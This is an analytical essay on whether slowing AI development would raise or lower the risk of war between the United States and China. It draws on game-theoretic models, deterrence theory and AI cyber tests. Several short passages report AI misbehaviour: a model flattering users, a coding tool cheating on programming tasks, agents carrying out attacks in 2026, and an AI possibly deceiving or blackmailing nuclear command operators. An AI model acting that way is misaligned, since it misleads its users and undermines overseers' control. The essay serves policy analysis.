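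Some argue that the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if one of three conditions held. The first is that its rivals have not grasped what superintelligence would mean, but then it would have nobody to race against. The second is that it can hide its progress, which is unlikely because the project would need huge data centres and a great deal of electricity. The third is that China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning that it does not need to attack. For that, the race would have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety, although supporters of racing often say that a lead would give it that time.

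A unilateral slowdown could reduce the danger of war. If American labs slowed down, Chinese leaders would see that American dominance was no longer close, and they would have less to lose by waiting. An attack that might have seemed necessary would now bring the same risks for a smaller benefit. Simulations give some support to the fear that a country falling behind would attack. In a war game about the AI race that Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, the players who were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict, though players do not have to live with the results. The calming effect depends on China being able to see the slowdown. If Chinese intelligence thought that American labs were continuing in secret, the pause would not reassure Chinese leaders.

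However, Katzke and Futerman do not recommend slowing down alone. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their illustration, both sides score 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race, and if only one races, it scores 2 and the other 0. (Their printed table reverses the last two scores, which doesn't fit a trust dilemma, but the text makes the intended order clear.) Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then scores 10q on average and racing scores 1 + q, so holding back is better for a state if q is above one ninth, or about 11 percent.

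That encouragingly low threshold comes from the invented payoffs. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 2, holding back would make sense only if each side saw at least a one-in-three chance that the other would hold back too. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be the better choice, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival is certain to race, holding back is a mistake under any of these payoffs.

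### When would China return the restraint?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, models the same choice more explicitly. It considers two equal countries, exactly one of which will develop AGI first. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one with less attention to safety. The first to develop AGI receives a benefit, A, and the other a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, which covers misuse, loss of control and great-power war.

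A country's average payoff is then:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival keeps to the baseline, restraint is the better reply when

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The right-hand side is what a country gains, on average, from its better chance of being first. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, that gain is 12. With c at 20, a country whose rival holds back does better to hold back too (70) than to accelerate (62). But if the rival accelerates, the country gets 50 by accelerating too and 38 by keeping to the baseline. In this model, the best reply to acceleration is to accelerate, however large c is.

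The reason is the assumption that one reckless country creates all of the danger. The other country suffers the harm c whatever it does, so slowing down doesn't make it any safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the danger might instead be greater when both countries accelerate. Suppose the harm is c₁ if one accelerates and c₂ if both do. Slowing down alone is then worthwhile if c₂ − c₁ is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 12 in the example. So a unilateral slowdown can make sense even if the rival never slows down, provided that the country would add enough danger by accelerating too. The risk of an American lab losing control of its AI would be an example, if American labs are the ones closest to building something uncontrollable.

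In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly whether to hold back or accelerate until AGI arrives. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. Restraint can then last if AGI seems far enough away and both countries benefit more in the meantime from holding back than from racing. As AGI gets closer, the prize for being first matters more and those interim benefits matter less, so an offer of restraint is more likely to succeed if made early. The threat to retaliate works only if each country can tell whether the other has accelerated.

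Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repeated play. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but both end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option to strike first makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes growing risks to everyone, such as misuse or AI that escapes human control. If sabotage is the better choice whatever the other side does, as it is in his starting game, a country that slowed down alone could not expect its rival to refrain from sabotaging it.

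Fear of domination has two opposite effects in these models. It makes coming second look worse, which lowers B and strengthens the temptation to race. It also makes the loser more likely to attack in desperation, which raises c and strengthens the case for restraint. Abraham and colleagues treat B and c as independent, though they list this as something to change in later work. Supporters of racing tend to emphasise the lower B, and Katzke and Futerman the higher c.

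### How the size of the lead changes the answer

When the leader has a large lead, the calming effect of a slowdown probably dominates. The leader can give up some months and still be ahead, so its rival gains no opening, while the prospect of American dominance recedes. The leader also loses little of its chance of being first. In the example above, being first is worth 60 more than being second, so a drop in that chance from 90 to 85 percent is a loss of only 3. For a narrow leader, a drop from 55 to 30 percent is a loss of 15.

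The claim that a pause provokes conflict is strongest when the lead is small. A pause long enough to improve safety would then probably let the rival overtake, with all the dangers of a change of leader. It would also do less to reduce the rival's incentive to attack, because a rival close behind still hopes to win and already has little reason to attack. Even then, the country that paused is more likely to resume development than to start a war.

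Automated research makes it hard to tell a small lead from a large one. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, a small lead could grow rapidly once one side has AI that can do AI research by itself. China might therefore fear an American lead of only a few months, and an American slowdown just before AI reaches that point would reduce this fear more than a much earlier one. It would also be the riskiest time to slow down alone, because a Chinese lab that automated AI research first could pull ahead in the same way.

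Nobody outside the leading labs can compare their unreleased models, so the size of the lead is unknown. This uncertainty probably makes a deliberate attack less likely, because leaders could not tell how soon a rival would overtake them. They may also lack the means. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that threats to sabotage a rival's AI are not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry them out without nuclear weapons. But leaders can restart a race without knowing the size of the lead, as the missile scare of the 1970s showed. While the lead is unknown, the main danger of a unilateral slowdown is that a rumour or a surprising Chinese model sets off a panic that ends it. The American companies' pause in July 2026 was too short to test this.

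A pause would be less fragile if falling behind were less dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States focus on resilience and ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. They do not offer this as support for a slowdown, but a country with such defences could let a rival draw level for a while without having to choose between attacking and racing again.

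## Does a longer wait for advanced AI leave more room for miscalculation?

A slowdown would also leave the United States and China uncertain about each other for longer. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND, contains opposing views on how much that matters. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the wait for AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that the pace of the race is itself a danger.

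### The case for a shorter wait

Kreps thinks AI sharpens the security dilemma because rivals cannot easily see each other's progress. Missiles can be counted, but progress in AI lies in code, data and private computing clusters, and the companies that own these may act in ways their governments never intended. She gives the example of 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects similar trouble in what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", when everyone knows that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are to it.

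She assumes that this period could be long, with full AGI 15 to 30 years away. She also assumes moderate transparency, meaning that governments and rival companies can see test results, the computing power used in training and other signs of progress, but not the models themselves. She expects governments to use AGI mainly for forecasting. Leaders considering a blockade, for example, could simulate how the other side would respond. If both governments ran compatible simulations, each would have a better idea of what the other would treat as a provocation.

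The assumption about forecasting is probably the weakest. Washington could also use an accurate forecast of how Beijing would react to a blockade to judge how far it can push Beijing. The same system could plan cyberattacks, so its arrival might not reassure a rival. Kreps admits that transparency is also hard to achieve. A state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may put itself at a disadvantage, and she thinks China might prefer secrecy for that reason.

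### The case against hurrying

Brundage expects a much shorter wait. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, AGI would arrive about a decade before the earliest date Kreps gives, even with Amodei's extra year or two added.

Brundage's evidence that competition makes companies careless comes from how they release models. Companies sometimes used to hold a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. Better testing methods explain part of the change. But OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and Anthropic's coding tool sometimes cheated at programming tasks. Brundage thinks companies knew about such faults before release or could easily have found them. OpenAI, Anthropic and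 Google DeepMind had also each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if a competitor did.

Carelessness could lead to war once armies depend on AI systems. Brundage expects armies to automate because one that is slower than its rivals would be at a serious disadvantage. He fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the 2010 stock market flash crash. He also fears a preventive war by a state that thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. In the Cold War, governments had years to work out theories of deterrence and set up military contacts, while the situation in AI can change within weeks. He therefore sees the early nuclear age as a reason for taking time, though Kreps draws from it a warning about a long period of uncertainty.

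Kreps and Brundage both want governments to track computing power and audit hardware, but they disagree about whether faster AI development makes a mistaken war more or less likely. Suppose the chance of such a war is 2 percent in each year of the wait for advanced AI. The total chance is then 9.6 percent over five years and 13.2 percent over seven. Extending the wait from five years to seven would therefore reduce the total risk only if it also lowered the yearly chance below about 1.4 percent. Kreps thinks the yearly chance depends mainly on how little rivals can see of each other's AI development, which a slowdown does not change by itself. Brundage thinks it depends heavily on how rushed they are. In the same volume, Fearon doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence but agrees that shorter timelines could lead to more panicked responses.

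Events since then favour Brundage on how soon AGI will arrive. He was too early in predicting that AI would surpass people in almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, but AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and a wait of 15 to 30 years now looks much too long. The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 are the kind of failure he expected, although it is hard to know how much competition contributed to them. Both companies then paused training, which they would have been less likely to do if competition always outweighed caution.

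Faster progress has not made the race much easier for outsiders to observe. The acceleration that alarmed Amodei came mainly from AI systems doing research inside the labs, where outsiders see least. But the alarm led to some openness, including Anthropic's promise to outside evaluators and the new incident channel between Washington and Beijing. This partly supports Kreps, because rapid progress that everyone could see gave rivals a shared fear. Yet the executives who shared that fear asked for a slower race, and they have so far disclosed much too little for either government to judge how close the other is to AGI.

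### How hidden arming can cause a war

Debs and Monteiro showed in *Known Unknowns* (International Organization, 2014) that secrecy can cause a war between states that would otherwise stay at peace. In their model, a state decides whether to invest in military power that will be ready only later. A rival that could attack before then may or may not detect the investment. If the rival is certain to detect it, the threat of attack deters the state from investing, and there is no war. Kocher points out in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* that the commitment problem cannot cause a war in this case, because the threat prevents the power shift that would have created the problem.

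If a state can hide its investment, it may gamble on arming in secret and presenting its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, and the state it attacks may not have been arming.

A simplified example with invented numbers, which leaves out bargaining, shows how this happens. A secret programme costs 30, and its success is worth 100 to the state that runs it and costs its rival 100. An attack stops the programme, at a cost of 20 to the attacker and 60 to the target. The rival has a chance s of detecting the programme in time, and attacks if it does. If it never attacks without evidence, the programme is worth, on average,

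100(1 − s) − 60s − 30 = 70 − 160s

This is negative once s is above about 0.44, so the rival's intelligence does not have to be perfect to deter arming.

At s = 0.2, the programme is worth 38, so a state whose rival always waited for evidence would arm. But a rival that was sure of this would attack without waiting. The only stable outcome is for one state to arm some of the time and the other to attack sometimes on suspicion alone. The rival will alternate between attacking and waiting only if it thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden programme, because it loses 20 by attacking and 100 by failing to stop a programme. So four out of five attacks without evidence hit a state that is not arming. If the rival lost only 10 by attacking, it would be nine out of ten. A state that loses less by attacking needs less suspicion to attack, so a larger share of its attacks are mistakes.

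If the losses from an attack exceeded 100, the rival would never attack. The other state would arm, and power would shift without a war. The United States and China may be in this position, because either could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The example also gives a reason to prefer slower development, because secret work could be less tempting if AGI takes longer to build, provided the rival can still act on what it finds. If the rival has a 15 percent chance of discovering the programme each year, it will discover a one-year programme 15 percent of the time and a four-year programme 48 percent of the time, which is enough to deter the longer one.

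Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Saddam Hussein had no active nuclear programme, but the Bush administration believed that he did. In the comments below Kocher's article, the political scientist David Lake objects that there was no uncertainty in this case, because everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing forbidden weapons. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States invaded anyway. If Lake is right, more information might not have prevented the war, because transparency helps only if leaders are willing to believe the evidence.

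States sometimes deliberately leave their rivals in doubt. A government without nuclear weapons might deter an attack by letting others suspect that it has them, which is cheaper than building them. Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, compared this with the case where outsiders can verify what a state has built. They found that doubt works well for both sides only under limited conditions, and otherwise leads to arming and conflict.

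The theory of hidden arming only partly fits AI. Kocher thought the United States was unlikely to fight a preventive war with China because the most worrying shift he could imagine, a Chinese navy with global reach, would take decades to build in plain view. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but it looks much the same from outside whether its models answer customers' questions or break into military networks, and an observer cannot see how capable they are.

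### How suspicion grows over time

A government that suspects its rival can watch and wait before deciding what to do. In the model in Bas and Coe (2016), *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, states attack only when their rival seems close to getting a nuclear weapon. The outcome depends partly on luck, because the programme may advance before anyone notices, or the watching state may attack while the programme is still at an early stage.

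The rival's programme has two stages. In each period it has a chance ε (epsilon) of moving from the first to the second, and once there a chance λ (lambda) of producing a weapon. Sometimes the watching state learns which stage the programme has reached, and sometimes it learns nothing. News that the programme is still in the first stage resets its suspicion to zero. After i periods without news, Bas and Coe show, it should put the chance that the programme has reached the second stage at

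x/(1 + x), where x = ε(α + α² + … + αⁱ) and α = (1 − λ)/(1 − ε)

The table gives this estimate for a programme with ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.1 a year, and for one that moves half as fast.

| Years without news | Full pace | Half pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 32% | 18% |
| 4 | 52% | 31% |
| 8 | 74% | 51% |

The state watching its rival becomes more suspicious even though nothing has happened. In the model, that state learns immediately if its rival obtains a weapon. It might not learn that a foreign lab had built a superintelligence, so seeing no sign of one would be even less reassuring.

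An attack is not always worthwhile, even when a state is sure its rival is in the last stage. Suppose the watching state has a 90 percent chance of winning a war now and would have a 50 percent chance once its rival had the weapon, and that each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of everything they are dividing by fighting. Fighting now is worth 80 percent of the total to the watching state. Once armed, the rival could insist on 40 percent, leaving the watching state 60. But the rival may be years from finishing, and the watching state gives less weight to losses that far away. With the discount factor δ at 0.95, it attacks if the rival's chance of finishing is above about 5 percent a year. At 0.99, about 1 percent is enough. So patient leaders might attack even if they expected the last stage to take decades, and slowing it by a year or two would not dissuade them.

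There is some evidence from past nuclear programmes that timing matters, although states rarely attacked even when a programme seemed close to success. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe examined 219 cases and found preventive attacks in about 6 percent of those where observers judged a nuclear programme to be less than four years from success, and in 1.9 percent of the others. States were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the programme seemed close.

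Bas and Coe also warn that delaying a nuclear programme or monitoring it better can encourage a state to pursue the bomb. Better monitoring, for instance, sometimes shows that a programme has made little progress, and a rival may then relax while the programme advances. This makes a preventive war less likely but a power shift more likely. That may be an improvement if the goal is to avoid war, though someone who wants to stop China or the United States from reaching AGI would call it a failure.

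### When doubt keeps the peace

Uncertainty about the size of a shift in power can also prevent war. Suppose again that each side would lose a tenth of the value of what they are dividing if they fought, and that the shift is about to happen. A patient declining state then fights if it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 20 percentage points, because war would destroy a fifth of the total. A certain rise of 30 points would therefore lead to war. If the declining state instead saw a 50% chance of that rise and a 50% chance of no change, the expected rise would be 15 points and it would not fight.

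In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Bas and Schub (2017) model states that have to estimate future power from past and present capabilities. They conclude that theories that assume leaders know how power will shift predict too many wars, and their tests on power shifts and wars between states support this. Expectations still matter, since *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) found that a state was more likely to be attacked if its chance of winning a future war was expected to rise. But a Vanderbilt University dissertation, *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, found that large shifts are less likely to provoke war when they are more uncertain.

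However, uncertainty does not always reassure governments. In this example, a 50% chance of a 60-point rise is as dangerous as a certain 30-point rise. Most historical forecasts of power concern armies and economies, which rarely change that much, so governments that are uncertain about them can usually still hope. Forecasts of superintelligence include the possibility of total defeat. A government that saw even a modest chance of total defeat might fear the average outcome more than a government that expected steady, ordinary progress.

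### Whether length or secrecy does the harm

The table suggests that the length of the wait matters less than Kreps fears. At full pace, suspicion passes 50 percent after four years without news, and at half pace after eight. If a slowdown doubles the wait for AGI and changes nothing else, the rivals end up about as suspicious as they would have been without it. But they would spend twice as many years suspicious of each other, and an accident or a false report could set off a crisis in any of those years.

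Regular, credible news makes a much bigger difference. If each side learned every year that the other was still in the first stage, suspicion would never rise above 18 percent at full pace or 10 percent at half pace. News stays useful for longer in a slower race because less can happen before the next update. Slowing down therefore adds most to safety when the two sides also find ways to inspect each other.

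Secrecy, then, causes most of the harm, but a slowdown can create secrecy. Companies now advertise their progress to attract customers and investors. If a government or a treaty limited that progress, a lab that exceeded the limit would have strong reason to hide its results. An agreed slowdown without verification could therefore leave Washington and Beijing knowing less about each other than they do in an open race. Kreps's argument for speed is strongest in this case.

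The timing of a slowdown also matters. A visible slowdown years before AGI gives a worried state evidence that it can safely wait. If both sides stop just short of AGI, each knows that the other might finish quickly, and any rumour of a secret training run could become a reason to attack. Bas and Coe find that deals to stop nuclear programmes are most likely either early in a programme or when the programme seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and continue its programme. If the same holds for AI, a government might keep racing because it expects a better offer when it is close to AGI, which is also when mistakes are most dangerous.

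States can also use negotiations to hide continued work. In the Vanderbilt dissertation's model, a rising state drags out talks while it grows stronger, and its rival tolerates the delay because it cannot tell stalling from ordinary difficulties. Power then shifts peacefully. But if American or Chinese officials suspected the other side of using slowdown talks this way, they would have a reason to speed up their own AI development during the talks.

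## Could AI shift power enough to make attacking a nuclear-armed rival worthwhile?

A declining state has a strong reason to start a preventive war only if it expects to lose a lot of power, and a second-strike force usually limits how much it can lose. So the argument that fast AI progress could cause a war between the United States and China depends on whether AI can remove that protection, or whether leaders believe it can.

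### How fast did AI improve in 2026?

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the perplexity of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model would have to choose between at each step of a text, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI measured it on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

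*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. Until February 2026, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity went from falling about 2 percent a year to about 14 percent. On the fitted lines, OpenAI's models improved more between February and November 2026 than they had from 2022 to February 2026.

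The new pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026) suggests a mundane explanation for it. OpenAI had failed to scale up this part of training for two years, and then applied two years of research at once in a model known as Spud, in about March 2026. Larger training runs followed. If this is right, part of the jump was OpenAI catching up to where it might already have been.

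Perplexity is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although nearly three years separate them. Models became far more useful in those years, but almost all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. As Kaplan also notes, perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write software. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits the sample of code was small.

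A British test comes closer to measuring a capability an army could use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had AI models attack it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

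AISI had not deliberately left a weak point for the models to find. A model had first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

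Twelve successes out of 12 also don't prove that a model is highly reliable. A model that failed one time in five would still have about a 7 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. That failure rate would hardly matter to a criminal, who can try again, but it would matter a great deal to a government that wanted to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once.

Neither measurement shows how quickly military power is shifting. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories to build it, and an army then has to learn to use the drones. People and organisations must agree on thousands of small decisions along the way. Hacking is the main exception, because an attacker can copy software immediately.

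### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Submarines survive a first strike by hiding in the ocean, and mobile missile launchers by moving around on land. AI might find all of them by combining satellite images, underwater sound and intercepted signals, which would let an attacker destroy them at the same time. Fearon thinks an enormous number of things would have to go right for this to work. Nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions or check the assumptions behind a simulation of it. Even a superintelligence might be unable to tell whether its forecast of the attack was any good.

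The defender can also use decoys and move its launchers at random. No amount of intelligence would let an attacker predict random movements, although randomness doesn't hide where a launcher is now. Fearon broadly agrees with Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that AI would not make a disarming first strike possible, largely because it is so hard to combine data from many kinds of sensors into one reliable picture.

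The attack would have to be close to perfect. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear missiles on submarines and trucks, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. Ten survive on average. If the attacker's missile defence then stops 90 percent of those, one gets through on average, and the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent. Raising both success rates to 99 percent cuts that chance to 2 percent. But this assumes that each missile's fate is independent of the others. In practice, one type of decoy that the attacker's AI failed to recognise could save dozens of missiles, and one successful cyberattack could disable dozens.

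Missile defence is also hard to test. A national shield would depend on thousands of hardware and software components and on people who could make mistakes, and nobody could try it against a full-scale attack. Fearon adds that a state does not need missiles to deliver a bomb. If smugglers can bring large amounts of drugs into a country, a government facing an excellent shield might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities and leave them there. That might preserve deterrence, but it would be very dangerous, because the discovery of one device could start a war.

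AISI's test is most relevant to the third route, an attack on the computers and communications that leaders use to order a nuclear launch. Fearon's answer is to physically disconnect these systems from all other networks. An AI might get around that by deceiving or blackmailing their operators, and Fearon says he is not sure what anyone could do about this. He adds that if an AI could control a country's officials, that country would have even bigger problems than its nuclear weapons.

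A government that feared losing its command system might also let computers launch its weapons automatically. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Such a system makes a disarming strike less attractive but an accidental launch more likely. Several of these countermeasures would reduce one cause of war while adding another, and Fearon himself warns that a race to restore secure nuclear forces could be dangerous.

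Countermeasures also take time. If AI gave one side a way to track submarines within a year, and the other side needed three years to build better decoys, the second side's submarines would be exposed for two years. Slowing the work on tracking would shorten that gap, but a general slowdown might also delay the decoys, since AI can help hide weapons as well as find them. A slowdown protects nuclear deterrence best if governments use the time to make their forces harder to destroy.

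### Might superintelligence get around all of this?

Fearon compares some discussions of AGI to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players invent the rules as they go. If AGI could do anything physics allows, no defence would ever look good enough, and the only sensible policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

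Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. They compare people who ask whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

The gorilla comparison is a good reason to doubt any firm conclusion, but it doesn't show that a disarming strike is possible. Some of Fearon's limits apply however intelligent the attacker is. No attacker can know the result of a coin toss in advance or rehearse a nuclear attack on its rival. Other limits, such as decoys and command systems kept separate from other networks, depend on the defender keeping up. A superintelligence might well find a way past those before a much less capable defender noticed. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest when the lead is narrow, and weakest when one state can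 do years of research in the time its rival does months' worth.

In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that whether leaders attack depends on what they believe AGI can do, even if they are wrong. If Chinese leaders thought that the United States would soon be able to destroy their nuclear weapons, they might act on that fear even if this were impossible. A false fear could also make a state quicker to use force in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan. Better engineering of submarines and command systems therefore reduces this danger only if the worried government knows that it works.

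### Who would attack, and when?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025), Burdette and colleagues found that a preventive war over AI is unlikely in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest rank this estimate of the danger among the lowest. They place Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed deterrence by sabotage (mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM), at the other extreme.

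A rough calculation, which is not from the RAND study, shows how both findings could be true. Imagine a leader who fears two disasters, domination by a rival and nuclear retaliation:

- b is the chance that the rival will gain a decisive advantage if nobody stops it.
- e is the chance that an attack would prevent this.
- r is the chance that the attack would bring nuclear retaliation.
- h is how many times worse retaliation would be than domination.

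Attacking is better than waiting if

b × e > h × r

Suppose a state is behind, b is 0.3, e is 0.2 and h is 1, so that its leaders consider domination as bad as a nuclear attack. They should attack only if they think the risk of retaliation is below 6 percent. Few leaders could believe the risk of bombing data centres in the United States or China was that low. To stop its rival from gaining the power to disarm it, the state would have to attack while the rival's own nuclear weapons still worked.

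A state that already had AGI might see better odds. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that its rival will soon catch up, and its AI gives an attack a 60 percent chance of preventing that. Losing a monopoly is less bad than being dominated, so assume that retaliation would be three times as bad as losing the monopoly. The state would then attack if it put the risk of retaliation below 18 percent, which it might do if it trusted its AI to limit the retaliation. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the leader may be more dangerous than the follower, even though the follower has more to fear.

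Slowing AI changes each part of this calculation differently.

The belief b falls for a follower that can see the leader slowing down, but rises for a leader that slows down alone. Before anyone has AGI, the leader can speed up again. Once one state has a monopoly on AGI, a unilateral slowdown could be more dangerous, because it would give that state more time to consider using its advantage before losing it. If both states slowed down well before AGI and then approached it together, neither would have a monopoly to defend.

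An attack also achieves less in a slow race, which lowers e. Suppose a raid delays a rival by one year. If the rival is six months from a decisive advantage, that year could save the attacker. If the rival is ten years away, it can rebuild and spread out its data centres long before it gains that advantage, so the attacker would have to strike repeatedly and risk retaliation each time.

The risk of retaliation, r, depends more on the kind of attack than on the pace of AI. Missiles would make the attacker obvious, while a cyberattack or sabotage might remain anonymous. Mueller notes that anonymity makes such attacks harder to deter by threatening punishment. They are also less likely to stop a large programme for long. A slowdown can keep r high if the target uses the time to secure its nuclear forces, but it does little to discourage covert sabotage.

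A rival's intentions mostly determine how bad its domination would be compared with nuclear retaliation. Slowing AI development does not by itself change those intentions, but it might give leaders time to learn more about them.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons for and against expecting a preventive war, without quantifying them. One reason to doubt it is that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence, so they may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's programme. Finally, both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless.

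However, leaders have risked nuclear war rather than accept a rival's gain, as US leaders did in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war. An AI race would raise the stakes of any crisis there.

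Leaders will find it hard to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction when company heads warn about it in public and Washington and Beijing plan talks about AI, so their disbelief is already a weaker reason for reassurance than it looks. The warnings might bring about a slowdown, but they also give governments reason to think that AI could decide which of them is stronger. If leaders accepted the warnings but rejected the slowdown, they might fear each other more than before.

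Rendall and colleagues also describe how the race could cause a war that nobody planned as preventive. One state might secretly break into another's military networks before a crisis. The victim, unaware that its forces no longer worked properly, would expect to do well in a war, and so would the attacker. Both might then refuse to compromise. Rapid progress in hacking makes this more plausible than a disarming nuclear strike, since the attacker would need to damage only some of its rival's forces.

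### Can the leader reassure rivals without slowing down?

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could keep developing AI and still convince other countries that it would not use AI to destroy them. Under a strategy they call restraint, the United States would promise not to threaten its rivals' survival, even if it gained a decisive advantage over them. It would do this for its own benefit, to avoid a destructive war. The strategy has some precedent, since at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

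The promise would have to remain believable after the United States had become much stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, which is a severe form of the commitment problem. Suppose any government that broke its promise would lose 20 in reputation, but an aggressive government could gain 100 by breaking it. An aggressive government would then make the same promise as a peaceful one and break it later, so a rival could not use the promise to tell them apart. Even a large financial penalty might become trivial if AI made the country far richer.

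Loss of reputation is probably too small a penalty to deter a state from breaking its promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if they thought the country had gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a state that could dictate terms to everyone would have little reason to worry about that.

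The other difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem, is that governments change. Chinese leaders might trust the present American president but not the next one, or might expect power itself to make any president more aggressive. If each new president had a 20 percent chance of being willing to use AI against China's survival, there would be a 49 percent chance that at least one of the next three would be.

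Patell and Guest therefore also look for ways the United States could make itself unable to destroy its rivals, which they call foreclosure guarantees. Rivals would then not need to trust its intentions. The broader set of measures they sketch includes hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities, and rules about other countries' sovereignty in the documents that set out how a model should behave. They consider some of the stronger measures highly speculative because they depend on technology that does not exist yet. A rival would also need a way to check that nobody had secretly changed the hardware or the rules.

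A promise by the American government could matter even though private companies build the leading American models. The government buys AI from these companies, and rivals may treat company and state as one. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. A Chinese government that reasons this way would want reassurance from Washington even if the most powerful AI belonged to a company.

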